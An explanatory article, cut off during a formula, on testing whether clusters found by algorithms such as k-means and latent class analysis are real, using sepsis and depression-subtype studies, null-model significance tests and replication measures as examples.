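# How experts validate new categories discovered by machine learning

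## What a machine-discovered category is, and what would make it real

A machine-discovered category is a group that an algorithm picks out of data when nobody has told it in advance what the groups are. The members may be patients, tissue samples, or patterns of activity inside an AI model. Experts then have to decide whether the group corresponds to something in the world or only to the way the algorithm cuts up data. Medicine has the longest record of trying, because researchers have for decades used such algorithms to look for subtypes, meaning groups of patients within a single diagnosis. (Medical authors also write "phenotype", "subphenotype", "biotype" and "endotype", and do not agree on the differences.)

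Sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection, is one example. According to the review *Sepsis biomarkers and diagnostic tools with a focus on machine learning*, Seymour and colleagues used the routine hospital records of 63,858 patients. The inputs were 29 ordinary variables, such as vital signs, white blood cell counts and blood levels of glucose and sodium, according to another review, *The 15th Anniversary of Life—Sepsis Trials*. The algorithm returned four groups that no doctor had named, so the team called them alpha, beta, gamma and delta. They could not tell from the output alone whether sepsis comes in four kinds or whether they had divided one varied condition into four convenient groups.

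### How k-means makes groups

Clustering is the general name for sorting cases by similarity without a list of right answers, and k-means, a version of which produced the sepsis groups, is one of the most popular ways of doing it. Each patient becomes a point in a space with one dimension per measurement, so that patients with similar measurements lie close together. Bock (2008), in *Origins and extensions of the k-means algorithm in cluster analysis*, sets out the procedure:

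1. The analyst chooses k, the number of groups.
2. The algorithm places k centroids, the points that will serve as the groups' centres. Any starting positions will do.
3. It assigns every patient to the nearest centroid.
4. It moves each centroid to the average position of the patients now assigned to it.
5. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

The quantity that this procedure pushes down is the within-cluster sum of squares:

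$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ \sum_{x \in C_i} \lVert x - \bar{x}_{C_i} \rVert^2$$

Here $C_i$ is the i-th group, $x$ is a patient in it, and $\bar{x}_{C_i}$ is the group's centroid. The total is the sum of every patient's squared distance from the centroid of his or her own group. Neither the assigning step nor the averaging step can raise this total, so the procedure eventually settles. It usually settles in a local minimum, an arrangement that neither step can improve even though a better one exists.

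A clustering algorithm can divide patients into groups even when no gap separates them. For example, seven patients might have blood values of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. If the algorithm is set to find two groups and its centroids start at 1 and 2, it puts patients 1 to 3 in one group and 4 to 7 in the other. This reduces the within-group sum of squares from 28 to 7. If the centroids start at 6 and 7 instead, patient 4 joins the lower group and the sum is again 7, so patient 4's group depends only on where the centroids started. The sum also cannot be used by itself to determine how many groups there are, because it keeps falling as groups are added, to 3 with three groups and to zero when every patient is a group of one.

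K-means returns k groups whatever the data look like. The textbook chapter *Clustering* says that clustering algorithms "will find clusters, even where there are none". MacQueen's 1967 paper *Some Methods for Classification and Analysis of Multivariate Observations*, which gave the method its name, illustrates this with an example. If points are spread evenly over a disk and divided into two groups, the balanced arrangements have the centroids opposite each other across the center, and every diameter works equally well. If the points were patients, the two groups would have different averages on several measurements, and a research team could easily write a plausible paragraph about each. Harrell (2024), in *The Burden of Demonstrating Statistical Validity of Clusters*, relays a colleague's remark that clustering often amounts to announcing that people over 65 are older than people under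 65.

None of this is a defect in k-means for the purposes its inventors had. The claim that its groups exist in nature came later, from users. MacQueen came to the method from a problem in communication. One person sees a data point and can send a second person only one of k messages. The second person then acts as if the point were the one that the message stands for, and the penalty grows with the square of the error, so the best code has the smallest sum of squares. Bock traces similar purposes in earlier work. In 1950 Dalenius was dividing a population into income bands for survey sampling, and in 1957 Lloyd was rounding off a voltage signal. Income bands can make a survey more accurate without being kinds of people. When MacQueen did turn to grouping similar cases, he said the aim was "not to find some unique, definitive grouping" and that investigators should use the method alongside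 theory and intuition.

### Latent class analysis

The main alternative in medical research, latent class analysis, does begin from the supposition that groups exist. It dates from work by Lazarsfeld in 1950. The model treats the patients as a mixture of hidden classes, each with its own typical distribution of every measurement, and it assumes that within a class the measurements are independent: once we know a patient's class, one measurement tells us nothing more about another. With $K$ classes, the probability of seeing a patient with measurements $x_1, \dots, x_m$ is then

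$$P(x_1,\dots,x_m)=\sum_{c=1}^{K}\pi_c\prod_{j=1}^{m}P(x_j \mid c)$$

where $\pi_c$ is the share of patients who belong to class $c$. Software looks for the shares and distributions that make the observed data most probable. It does not put anyone in a class. It gives each patient a probability of belonging to every class, and Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, offer the example of a person with a 10% chance of belonging to one class, 8% to another and 82% to a third. k-means would simply have filed that person under the nearest centroid.

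Because latent class analysis is a statistical model, analysts can also fit it with one class, then two, then three, and compare how well each version accounts for the data. In principle one class can come out best, so the comparison bears directly on whether the groups are real. Sinha, Calfee and Delucchi (2021), in *Practitioner's Guide to Latent Class Analysis*, consider the method sturdier than k-means partly for this reason. They also cite a simulation in which Magidson and Vermunt generated data with known classes. K-means misclassified about four times as many cases as latent class analysis, even though the data suited k-means.

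However, the model depends on an independence assumption that is hard to satisfy. Systolic and diastolic blood pressure, for example, rise and fall together in nearly everyone. A one-class model treats the two numbers as unrelated, so the analyst can account for the correlation only by adding classes, one for people with two low numbers and another for people with two high ones. Sinha and colleagues warn that strongly correlated measurements are likely to produce spurious classes in this way, and they closely examine any pair with a correlation above 0.5. A small bump in the data can also become a class if the analyst keeps increasing the number of classes. Sorgente and colleagues, who reviewed 313 published analyses, call the choice of that number "critical but subjective" and deny that there is one true model to find. Latent class analysis therefore gives better evidence than k-means that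 groups exist, but a good fit is still far from proof.

### What "real" can mean

Psychiatrists were arguing about whether their diagnostic categories were real long before machine learning, because most psychiatric diagnoses are syndromes. A syndrome is a pattern of symptoms that tend to occur together, and these have no known lesion or microbe behind them. A cluster of patients with similar measurements is also a pattern without a known cause.

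*Establishment of Diagnostic Validity in Psychiatric Illness* (Robins and Guze, 1970) was probably the first formal proposal for checking such a diagnosis. Robins and Guze proposed that researchers describe the clinical picture, including who gets the condition and what tends to set it off, look for laboratory findings, and write rules that exclude patients with other disorders. Researchers would also follow patients over time, to see whether the diagnosis holds and the illness runs a similar course, and study families, to see whether relatives have the condition more often than other people. Robins and Guze applied this to schizophrenia and found that patients with a good prognosis differed from those with a poor one in both follow-up and family studies. They concluded that good-prognosis "schizophrenia" was a different illness, not a mild form of the same one. Their criteria became very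 influential, and later authors added others, such as response to treatment.

In modern papers on machine-made subtypes, an algorithm often proposes the groups, and the researchers then show that the groups differ in laboratory values and survival. A flaw in Robins and Guze's original argument therefore still matters. Kendell and Jablensky (2003), in *Distinguishing Between the Validity and Utility of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, pointed out that Robins and Guze assumed from the start that disorders are separate entities and never considered that one might shade into the next. Robins and Guze took a raised rate of a disorder among patients' relatives as strong evidence of a distinct illness, although continuous variation would produce the same finding. When their criteria failed to predict outcomes perfectly, they inferred that the criteria needed refining, but refinement cannot help if no boundary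 separates good-prognosis from poor-prognosis cases.

Kendell and Jablensky therefore asked for a stricter criterion. They count a syndrome as valid only if a "zone of rarity" separates it from its neighbours and from normality, meaning that few people have symptoms in between. Some people have chromosome patterns intermediate between Down's syndrome and the usual set, but this casts no doubt on Down's syndrome because they are uncommon compared with those who clearly have the condition. Several surveys found that slightly changing the definition of major depression greatly changed how many people had it, so many people probably have symptoms close to the boundary, where the criterion requires there to be few.

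By this standard, most psychiatric diagnoses could not yet be called valid in 2003. Kendell and Jablensky noted that most attempts to find gaps had failed, but there had been few attempts of the right kind, and some had found gaps. One early cluster analysis that Kendell worked on found groups matching mania, depression and acute schizophrenia that stood out clearly from a background of mixed cases. Clustering can therefore pick up real structure, but its output looks much the same when there is none.

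Outside psychiatry, doctors seldom worry about gaps between syndromes, because they define most diseases by what has gone wrong in the body. Tuberculosis and lung cancer can look almost identical in the clinic, but they are different diseases because a bacterium causes only one of them. A category is real in this second sense if its members share a cause or mechanism. The two senses don't always coincide. An algorithm that saw only the symptoms of tuberculosis and lung cancer might well merge them, because those measurements would show no gap. Conversely, pathologists could tell the brain tissue of patients with Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease from that of patients with other brain diseases before anyone had conceived of the abnormal proteins involved. Kendell and Jablensky held that a gap between two syndromes would strongly suggest, but not prove, that they have different causes.

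Philosophers call categories that are real in the shared-cause sense natural kinds, meaning groupings that exist in nature whether or not anyone has a word for them. The standard examples are chemical elements. Every gold atom has 79 protons, nothing else does, and the number explains much of how gold behaves. Few categories in biology are so tidy, so Richard Boyd proposed a looser account in which a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. Members of a species resemble one another because of interbreeding, common descent and a shared way of life, even if no single trait belongs to all of them and only to them. This seems closer to what a disease subtype could be. Boyd's account allows for fuzzy edges and exceptions more readily than a strict demand for gaps does, but it also requires a mechanism, which a clustering algorithm cannot supply by itself. Finding a group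 of patients with high inflammatory markers does not explain why they have them. Sinha and colleagues similarly caution that researchers in their own field may choose a measurement because it stands for some biological pathway, and the resulting class may still have no clear link to that pathway.

### Useful without being discrete

In the weakest sense of "real", a category is real if it is worth using. Kendell and Jablensky call this utility and distinguish it from validity. A diagnosis has utility if it gives nontrivial information about prognosis or likely response to treatment, or if it yields testable claims about the condition's biological and social correlates. Schizophrenia is useful to a psychiatrist in this way, whether or not a gap separates it from neighboring conditions. Utility also comes in degrees and depends on the user's purpose. The official American definition of schizophrenia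 at the time predicted outcome well, partly because it required some chronicity, while a much broader definition was better for identifying something heritable. Both definitions can be useful, but at most one can be valid unless they select virtually the same people.

Not everyone separates validity from utility so sharply. Robert Spitzer, the main architect of the third edition of the American diagnostic manual, wrote of "clinical utility (validity)" as if the two were one thing. Aboraya, France and colleagues (2005), in *The Validity of Psychiatric Diagnosis Revisited*, quote with approval the view that validity is usually "a matter of degree", whereas Kendell and Jablensky hold that a category either is valid or is not. Part of this disagreement is over what "validity" means. The distinction is still useful for machine-made categories, because researchers can easily show that a new grouping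 predicts survival and then announce that they have discovered new forms of a disease. Excellent evidence for the prediction may be very weak evidence for the discovery.

High blood pressure is a clear case of a category that is merely useful. Kendell and Jablensky list it with diabetes and irritable bowel syndrome as conditions that run continuously from severe to absent, with no demonstrable zone of rarity, so doctors must draw the line on pragmatic grounds. Yet it would meet the 1970 criteria fairly well. People above the line have more strokes, tend to stay above it, and have relatives with high blood pressure. Doctors need a line to decide whom to treat, and a somewhat arbitrary one works well as long as they remember that patients just above and just below it are very similar.

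That last condition is easier to meet with one measurement than with 29. When an algorithm sets the boundaries, a patient at the edge of one cluster may be closer to someone in the next cluster than to the centre of her own. Harrell argues that giving only her cluster label is then misleading. He recommends reporting each patient's distance from every centre, or the probability of belonging to each group. If researchers still use only labels, he suggests a rough check that the groups are compact enough. For more than four patients in five, the distance to their own centre should be less than about a fifth of the typical distance between centres.

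Experts can test a proposed category in five ways. They can check whether the data contain groups at all by comparing the result with what the same method finds in simulated data that have none. They can run the method on new patients and see whether it finds the same groups. They can check whether the groups predict anything better than a simpler description does, such as age or a single severity score. They can look in randomised trials for a treatment that helps one group more than another. And they can ask specialists in the disease whether they recognise the groups and can explain why they exist.

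## Testing whether the data contain groups at all

Suppose that a blood marker follows a single bell curve across 200 patients, with no groups, and that a researcher divides the patients at the mean. The lower half will average about 0.8 standard deviations (exactly $\sqrt{2/\pi}$) below the overall mean, and the upper half the same distance above it. The square of that distance, 2/π or about 64%, is the share of the variance that lies between the halves. A t-test, the usual check on whether two averages differ by more than chance would produce, gives a t of about 19, and anything above 2 normally counts as significant. This result is worthless as evidence of groups, because the researcher used the marker to make the halves and so guaranteed that they would differ on it.

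Comparing the halves on another measurement doesn't solve the problem. If a second marker has a correlation of only 0.3 with the first, the halves will differ on it by about half a standard deviation, which is also a statistically significant difference among 200 patients. A table showing that new subtypes differ in symptoms or laboratory values is therefore weak evidence that the subtypes exist, because any cut through a continuous range will produce such a table if the range is related to something doctors measure.

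With several measurements the percentages change, because the cut runs along only one direction. *Non-Parametric Cluster Significance Testing with Reference to a Unimodal Null Distribution* (2016) includes the general derivation. Let $\lambda_1$ be the variance along the direction in which patients differ most, and $\sum_j \lambda_j$ the total over all directions. Halving a single multidimensional bell curve then leaves this share of the variance within the halves:

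$$1-\frac{2}{\pi}\cdot\frac{\lambda_1}{\sum_j \lambda_j}$$

One measurement gives 36%, as before, while two uncorrelated measurements with equal variance give 68%. No fixed percentage can therefore separate real groups from arbitrary ones, because the baseline for comparison depends on the shape of the data.

### Why the best number of clusters proves little

Researchers usually choose the number of clusters, k, with an index that rewards compact and well-separated groups. The Calinski-Harabasz index is

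$$CH=\frac{B/(k-1)}{W/(n-k)}$$

where $W$ is the within-cluster sum of squares, $B$ is the rest of the total sum of squares (the part due to differences between the clusters' averages) and $n$ is the number of patients. The two divisors partly offset the advantage that larger values of k would otherwise have. The silhouette index works patient by patient. If $a$ is a patient's average distance from the other members of her own cluster, and $b$ is her average distance from the members of the nearest other cluster, her silhouette is

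$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

A patient's silhouette score approaches 1 when she is well inside her own cluster, is near 0 when she is on the border between two clusters, and is negative when she would fit better in a neighboring cluster. The score for the whole clustering is the average over all patients.

Analysts compute one of these indices for a range of k, the number of groups, and choose the k with the highest value. The range can't include k = 1, because the first index would require dividing by zero and the second needs a neighbouring cluster. Some k always has the highest value, so the method selects at least two groups even when the data contain none.

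The 200 patients on the single bell curve have no clusters, but their Calinski-Harabasz index still rises with the number of groups. It is about 350 for the best possible division into two groups, 420 for three and 490 for four. An analyst who tried two, three and four would report that four clusters were optimal, and a graph of the index would appear to support this.

### Comparing the result with data that have no groups

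The remedy is to find out what the same method produces when there is nothing to find. One version, SigClust, dates from 2008, and *Statistical Significance of Clustering using Soft Thresholding* (2013) describes it as designed for datasets with many measurements and few cases. It counts a set of patients as one cluster if they could all have come from a single Gaussian, which is the bell curve in any number of dimensions and may be stretched in some directions. The procedure is then:

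1. Divide the real patients into two clusters with k-means and record the index, here the within-cluster sum of squares as a share of the total.
2. Estimate the spread of the real measurements and the correlations among them.
3. Draw many artificial datasets of the same size from a single Gaussian with that spread and those correlations.
4. Cluster each artificial dataset in the same way and record its index.
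5. Count how often an artificial dataset looks at least as clustered as the real one. That proportion is the p-value.

If only 1% of the groupless datasets do as well as the real data, a single Gaussian is a poor explanation of the real result, whereas 45% would make that result unremarkable. Published tests of this kind have become more common because, according to *Interpretable Clustering with the Distinguishability Criterion* (2024), researchers in many scientific applications consider it worse to announce a false cluster than to miss a true one.

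A low p-value doesn't establish that groups exist. In *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* (2023), the alternative hypothesis is only that the data don't come from a single Gaussian, and many continuous distributions aren't Gaussian. If patients are spread evenly along a range, with no peaks or gaps, splitting the range in half explains 75% of the variance, compared with 64% for a bell curve. With enough patients, the test would therefore report clusters. A marker with a long tail of high values can cause a similar error. Researchers can use a broader null, such as any distribution with a single peak, but *Algorithms for Internal Validation Clustering Measures in the Post Genomic Era* (2011) warns that no reference distribution suits every dataset with many measurements.

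The test can also miss real groups. *Cross-Study Replicability in Cluster Analysis* (2022) tried it on 1,000 simulated points from two equal groups. It worked when the groups were clearly separated, but the result depended on the distance between them. *Powerful Significance Testing for Unbalanced Clusters* also describes the criterion as unfair to small groups. For example, suppose 5% of patients have a distinct disease that raises a marker by four standard deviations. Separating them perfectly from everyone else explains only 43% of the marker's variance. Splitting a single bell curve in half explains more, so an index of this sort would count against the disease group.

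Some researchers shuffle the data instead of simulating it, for example by shuffling each measurement independently among the patients. This preserves each measurement's distribution but destroys the correlations between measurements, which makes the null model much easier to reject. Researchers would reject it even for height and weight in one continuous population, because tall people tend to be heavier. Readers of a paper that reports significant clusters therefore need to know what the null model left out.

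### Four subtypes of depression

Much of the argument about these tests in psychiatry concerns *Resting-state connectivity biomarkers define neurophysiological subtypes of depression*, an influential study by Drysdale, Grosenick and colleagues (2016). Doctors diagnose depression when a patient has at least five of nine symptoms, including low mood or a loss of interest or pleasure, so two patients can have the diagnosis and little else in common. The researchers looked for subtypes in brain scans instead of symptom lists. The scans recorded activity in 258 regions while people lay at rest. For each pair of regions, the researchers computed the connectivity, meaning how closely activity in the two rose and fell together, which gave 33,154 numbers per person.

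To find the subtypes, the team used data from 220 patients at two sites, all of whom were currently depressed and had tried at least two antidepressants without success. Most of the 33,154 brain connections measured probably have nothing to do with depression, and clustering on all of them might have grouped people by an irrelevant feature of their brains. So the team kept only the connections that correlated with at least one of 17 symptom ratings at P < 0.005.

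They then applied canonical correlation analysis to the selected connections and the symptoms. Given two sets of measurements on the same people, this method finds a weighted sum of each set so that the two sums correlate as strongly as possible. It then finds a second pair of sums, uncorrelated with the first pair, and so on. The first pair linked a brain score to loss of pleasure and slowed movement, and the second linked another brain score to anxiety and insomnia. The squared correlations were unusually high, at 0.91 and 0.95.

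Each patient was now a point on a plot whose axes were two brain scores. Drysdale and colleagues grouped the points by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each patient in a separate group and repeatedly merges the closest groups, producing a tree that the analyst can cut at any height. They cut the tree into four clusters, each with 20% to 34% of the patients. Four clusters gave the highest ratio of between-cluster to within-cluster variance while leaving the clusters large enough to compare.

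The researchers checked the result in several ways. The four groups had different symptom profiles, and so did the groups formed when 92 held-out patients were assigned to the clusters. When 50 patients were scanned again some weeks later, 90% were assigned to the same subtype. Classifiers built around the subtypes correctly distinguished patients from healthy people in 86.2% of 477 new cases.

The finding that attracted most interest concerned magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head stimulates part of the brain. Among the 124 patients who received it, 82.5% of those in subtype 1 improved, compared with 61.0% in subtype 3, 29.6% in subtype 4 and 25.0% in subtype 2, which had only 16 patients. The team counted patients as improved if their symptom score fell by more than a quarter. Drysdale and colleagues urged caution, called the four subtypes "just one, initial solution",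 and saw signs in the tree of further subtypes within them. They ran permutation tests on the accuracy of their classifiers but did not test whether the 220 patients could have come from one continuous population.

### The same procedure in 187 Dutch patients

Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure on 187 people with depression, an anxiety disorder or both, and added the missing tests. Some steps were unclear from the original paper, so they asked its corresponding author, who said that the number of connections kept had been about 80% of the number of patients. They therefore chose the 150 connections, out of 37,675, that correlated most strongly with any of 17 symptoms.

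Dinga and colleagues found that chance could explain the correlations between patients' brain data and their symptoms. The earlier findings had seemed to replicate, with canonical correlations of 0.99 and 0.97 and p-values below 0.0001 on the conventional significance test. The researchers then shuffled the symptom records so that each patient's brain data was paired with someone else's symptoms, and repeated the whole procedure, including the selection of connections, 1,999 times. The shuffled data routinely produced correlations as high as the real ones, giving p-values of 0.64 and 0.99.

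They also tested the weights on held-out patients. In each of ten rounds, they selected connections and fitted the analysis on nine-tenths of the patients, then computed the correlations in the remaining tenth. The correlations averaged 0.07 and -0.07, effectively zero.

The first of two problems was that the analysis had far too many adjustable weights for the number of patients. With 150 connections and 187 people, even a random symptom score would have a correlation of about 0.9 with the best weighted sum of random connections. Canonical correlation analysis can also choose the weights on the 17 symptoms, which can raise the correlation further. The analysis had about 1.3 people per variable, whereas introductory texts recommend between 10 and 42, as Dinga and colleagues note.

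The other problem was that the researchers selected the connections using the same data they then tested. In the original study, 33,154 connections and 17 symptoms make about 564,000 possible correlations. If brain and symptoms were completely unrelated, some 2,800 of these would still pass a threshold of p < 0.005. The connections that pass are the ones that happen to match the symptoms in these patients, so they still match when the next step of the analysis uses the same patients. The conventional significance test accounts for the 150 connections that enter the final analysis but not for the thousands that the researchers tried and discarded, which is how the same data could yield both p < 0.0001 and p = 0.64.

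When Dinga and colleagues clustered their data, the Calinski-Harabasz index and the silhouette were both highest at three clusters, with values of 109 and 0.34. They then drew artificial samples of 187 points from a single two-dimensional Gaussian, clustered each sample in the same way and kept the best value of each index. The p-values were 0.45 for the Calinski-Harabasz index and 0.19 for the silhouette, so values this high are common even when there are no clusters.

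When they left out a single person and reran the whole analysis, the weights of individual symptoms and connections changed dramatically, and so did patients' positions on the map. The original team had also checked stability, but they resampled the finished brain scores, so their check missed the two unstable steps, the selection and the canonical correlation analysis.

### What the failed tests do and don't refute

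Dinga and colleagues did not call their study a direct replication, and there are good reasons not to treat it as one. At the time of scanning, 30% of their patients were no longer depressed and another 34% had only mild symptoms. A quarter had an anxiety disorder without depression. Patients rated their own symptoms on questionnaires instead of being rated by clinicians. The scans came from four sites whose patients differed in severity, so correcting for site could have removed some of the real signal. But leaving out the patients with anxiety alone led to similar conclusions, and the central criticism doesn't depend on who the patients were. The procedure can produce near-perfect correlations and neat clusters from data with no real structure, so finding them in the 2016 paper was never strong evidence.

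The 92 held-out patients are a better defence. The original team had assigned them to subtypes using brain scans alone, and their symptoms matched the profiles found in the first 220. Dinga and colleagues accepted that this would be impossible if the brain measures and the symptoms were unrelated. The match is therefore evidence that the two are related, but not that the patients form four groups. If a brain score rises smoothly with anxiety, splitting new patients at the same score as before will again produce one group with more anxiety than the other. The same argument applies to the response to magnetic stimulation.

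Harrell's warning about patients at the edge of a cluster has practical consequences. Dinga and colleagues imagine a tiny change in such a patient's scan that moves her into the next subtype and lowers her predicted chance of responding from 80% to 20%. They would rather use the two brain scores directly, which they consider potentially valuable even if the subtypes are spurious.

### The original group's reanalysis

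Several members of the original team re-examined the question with a larger sample and a method less prone to fitting noise. In *Dimensional and Categorical Solutions to Parsing Depression Heterogeneity*, Dunlop, Grosenick and colleagues (2024) used 328 patients, all scanned on one machine. Their version of canonical correlation analysis penalises large weights. They selected connections using only the training data, and favoured those that were repeatedly selected when they resampled the patients.

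Three pairs of brain and symptom scores now held up in patients left out of the fitting, with correlations between 0.23 and 0.47. The pairs concerned mood and anxiety, loss of pleasure, and insomnia. A fourth pair had a correlation of only 0.08, which was not significant. The first three correlations are respectable for brain imaging and make it hard to argue that the relationship was an illusion, but they are far below 0.99. Even with the improved method, the best correlation was 0.91 in the training patients and 0.49 in the others, so quoting the training figure would still overstate the relationship.

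The evidence for groups is weaker. Dunlop and colleagues clustered patients on the first two brain scores and again found four subtypes, with p = 0.004. For their null, they shuffled the symptoms among patients, recomputed the brain scores and clustered those. Shuffling removes the link between brain and symptoms, so this null does not simulate the possibility Dinga's group had raised, that the link is real but patients vary continuously. A continuous link might change the spread of the scores enough to produce a low p-value even if there were no groups.

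Other results in the paper point towards continuity. Dunlop and colleagues found no significant clustering when they added the third score or when they used brain data without reference to symptoms. They acknowledge that the patients did not fall into "markedly discrete subgroups". They also found that patients with milder loss of pleasure did better with magnetic stimulation, and that the continuous score for loss of pleasure predicted remission by itself.

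Dunlop and colleagues said that this was not a replication, because some of the original patients were in the new sample. Two members of the group, Grosenick and Liston (2026), later wrote in their review, *Multimodal Representation Learning for Parsing Biological Heterogeneity in Psychiatric Neuroimaging*, that it "replicated key findings". The earlier description seems right. Grosenick and Liston also concede that the original type of analysis overfits small samples, and they report that the effects are consistently smaller where many patients have mild symptoms. That supports the complaint about Dinga's sample, but it also limits where the subtypes could be used.

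### Six subtypes from chosen circuits

Leanne Williams's group at Stanford applied Dinga's test to its own result. In *Personalized brain circuit scores identify clinically distinct biotypes in depression and anxiety* (2024), Tozzi, Zhang and colleagues studied 801 patients, 95% of them off medication. They clustered the patients on 41 measures of six brain circuits that earlier research had implicated in depression and anxiety, rather than searching tens of thousands of connections for ones that matched the symptoms. Some measures were recorded at rest and others while patients looked at emotional faces or had to hold back a response. The clustering didn't use symptoms, so this study avoids the circularity of the 2016 one.

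Tozzi and colleagues found six subtypes using hierarchical clustering. They then drew 10,000 artificial datasets from a single Gaussian with the same averages and correlations as the real data, and the real data had a higher silhouette score than nearly all of them (P = 0.016). They ran the same test on their own patients using three sets of measures from earlier subtype papers, including whole-brain connectivity of the kind that Drysdale's team had used. None of the three passed, and neither did the new circuit measures when the team left out the task scans and used only the resting ones.

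This is the best result in the field on this test, but the silhouette was 0.065, which means that patients were, on average, barely closer to members of their own cluster than to members of the nearest other cluster. Dinga's group had found a silhouette of 0.34 that was not significant, so the comparison with a null matters far more than the raw value (the two studies also measured distance differently, and in different numbers of dimensions). A large sample can show convincingly that the data depart from a Gaussian even when the departure is slight, whereas the zone of rarity that Kendell and Jablensky wanted would be a large departure.

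The test also didn't single out six clusters, since every solution with five or more passed it. The team settled on six partly because one of the resulting groups, which had 15 members, matched a prediction of their theory. The data could also have been non-Gaussian simply because the patients came from four studies that had recruited different kinds of people. The subtypes were unevenly distributed across those studies. Tozzi and colleagues corrected for differences between scanners, but they accept that demographic differences between the datasets might partly drive the groups.

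They also reported some differences in treatment response. For example, 64% of patients in the subtype with an overactive cognitive control circuit responded to the antidepressant venlafaxine. But 90% of the treatment comparisons had fewer than ten patients, and the team called for tests in new datasets. In *Biotypes in Depression and Anxiety*, on Psychiatry at the Margins, a psychiatrist welcomed the study as a milestone but thought it misleading to treat the six subtypes as categories into which each patient must fit. He preferred to see each patient as having a profile of circuit disturbances, and did not expect other samples to yield the same six subtypes.

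### Tests in 2025 and 2026

Studies of new samples have so far found other numbers of depression subtypes. *Heterogeneity of brain functional connectivity, transcriptome, and neurotransmitter profiles*, a 2025 study of 829 patients, reports two, one with unusually weak connectivity and one with unusually strong connectivity. *Functional connectivity–based classification and subtyping of major depression for precision mental health*, from 2026, reports three in each of two datasets. These studies used different algorithms and measures, so the counts don't strictly contradict one another. Still, if depression had a few sharply separate forms visible in brain connectivity, different methods should agree on roughly how many there are.

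There is also some doubt about the underlying signal. *The neuroimaging correlates of depression established across six large-scale datasets*, a 2025 meta-analysis, found no brain connection whose strength was related to depression severity after correcting for the number of connections tested. Grosenick and Liston respond to such findings by arguing that symptoms may reflect many small disturbances spread across the brain, which only a combined analysis can detect. The correlations found in held-out data in 2024 give this explanation some support.

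A randomised trial is now testing the four original subtypes by assigning magnetic stimulation based on each patient's subtype. It began in September 2021 and aims to enrol 348 patients at two sites, according to FindATrial's *Using brain connectivity to guide rTMS treatment for depression*. As of August 2026 it was still recruiting, and DataLookout's *Biomarker-guided rTMS for Treatment Resistant Depression* shows that its primary completion date had moved from April 2026 to April 2027. A good result would show that the subtypes are useful, but not whether they are discrete, since dividing patients by a cutoff on a continuous score can also guide treatment.

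*A Stratified Precision Medicine Trial Targeting Selective Mechanisms of Alpha 2A Agonism* describes a trial in the Williams group's line of research that defines a "cognitive" subtype of depression by cut-offs fixed in advance instead of by clusters. Patients qualify if they are at least moderately depressed and fall at least half a standard deviation below the healthy average, both on tests of cognitive control and in the activity of the corresponding brain region. The investigators rejected a stricter cut-off of two standard deviations partly because it would have captured only about 2.5% of participants. Doctors also define high blood pressure by a cut-off, and a category defined this way does not require a gap in the data.

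## Testing whether the same groups appear in new patients

A comparison with groupless data involves only one set of patients, but a subtype must also appear in patients at other hospitals if doctors are to use it. Testing this requires clustering new patients from scratch and comparing the resulting groups with the original ones. Researchers may also call subtypes "reproducible" or "validated" after clustering slightly altered versions of the same data or sorting new patients into the existing groups, but neither procedure tests whether the groups recur.

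### Stability, assignment and replication

A grouping is stable if the same patients end up together when the data change a little. Researchers often measure this with consensus clustering, which repeats the clustering on many random subsets of the patients. For each pair of patients, it records the fraction of runs including both that put them in the same cluster. If this fraction is close to zero or one for nearly every pair, the clusters are stable.

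Stable clusters need not be real. *M3C* (2020) describes a test of consensus clustering on simulated data that contained no clusters. The stability score kept improving as the number of clusters rose from two to ten, so the method selected ten, the highest number tested. MacQueen's disk helps explain how data without groups can produce stable clusters. Every diameter divides the disk into two clusters equally well, so a small change in the data can rotate the boundary. If the disk is stretched into a long ellipse, the best boundary always crosses the middle at right angles to the long axis. The two clusters are then very stable, even though the ellipse, like the disk, contains no separate groups.

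Sorting new patients into old groups is an even weaker check, because it can't fail. In the earlier example of seven patients with blood values from 1 to 7, k-means formed a low group with its centroid at 2 and a high group with its centroid at 5.5. Suppose a second hospital has seven patients with values from 3 to 9. The nearest-centroid rule puts one of them in the low group and six in the high group. Every patient has a nearest centroid, and the high group will always have higher values than the low group, so a table of the new groups will resemble the table of the old ones. If k-means runs afresh on the second hospital's patients, starting from the two lowest values, it puts 3, 4 and 5 in one group and 6 to 9 in the other, which moves the patients with values of 4 and 5 from the high group to the low group.

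Ullmann, Hennig and Boulesteix (2021), in *Validation of cluster analysis results on validation data*, use the term "result-based validation" for the nearest-centroid check and "method-based validation" for the fresh run. To see whether individual patients keep their groups, they recommend doing both on the new patients and comparing the two sets of labels. Researchers must also not use the new data to choose the algorithm or the number of clusters. The paper warns that a clustering chosen for its stability can still fail on new data.

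Replication doesn't prove that groups exist. If patients' data form the same long ellipse at two hospitals, a clustering algorithm will divide it in the same place at both, even though the ellipse contains no separate groups. *Reproducible Clusters from Microarray Research* (Garge, Page and colleagues, 2005) repeats an old observation that a replicable classification is not necessarily useful, but a useful one that describes a population must be replicable. A failure to replicate is therefore more informative than a success.

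### Measuring how well two groupings agree

Suppose 100 new patients each have two labels, one from the old centroids and one from a new clustering run, and both methods split the patients 50/50.

| | Fresh run: group 1 | Fresh run: group 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old centroids: group 1** | 35 | 15 | 50 |
| **Old centroids: group 2** | 15 | 35 | 50 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The labels match for 70 of the 100 patients. That sounds good, but two unrelated 50/50 splits would match for about 50. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

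$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching labels and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance, given the sizes of the groups. For the table, kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50), or 0.40. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it equals the level expected by chance.

Kappa requires the analyst to decide beforehand which new group corresponds to which old one. If the analyst swapped the names of the two new groups, agreement would fall to 30% and kappa to −0.40, although the groups themselves would be unchanged. The Adjusted Rand Index avoids the problem by counting pairs of patients and ignoring names:

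$$ARI=\frac{S-E}{\tfrac{1}{2}(A+B)-E},\qquad E=\frac{AB}{\binom{n}{2}}$$

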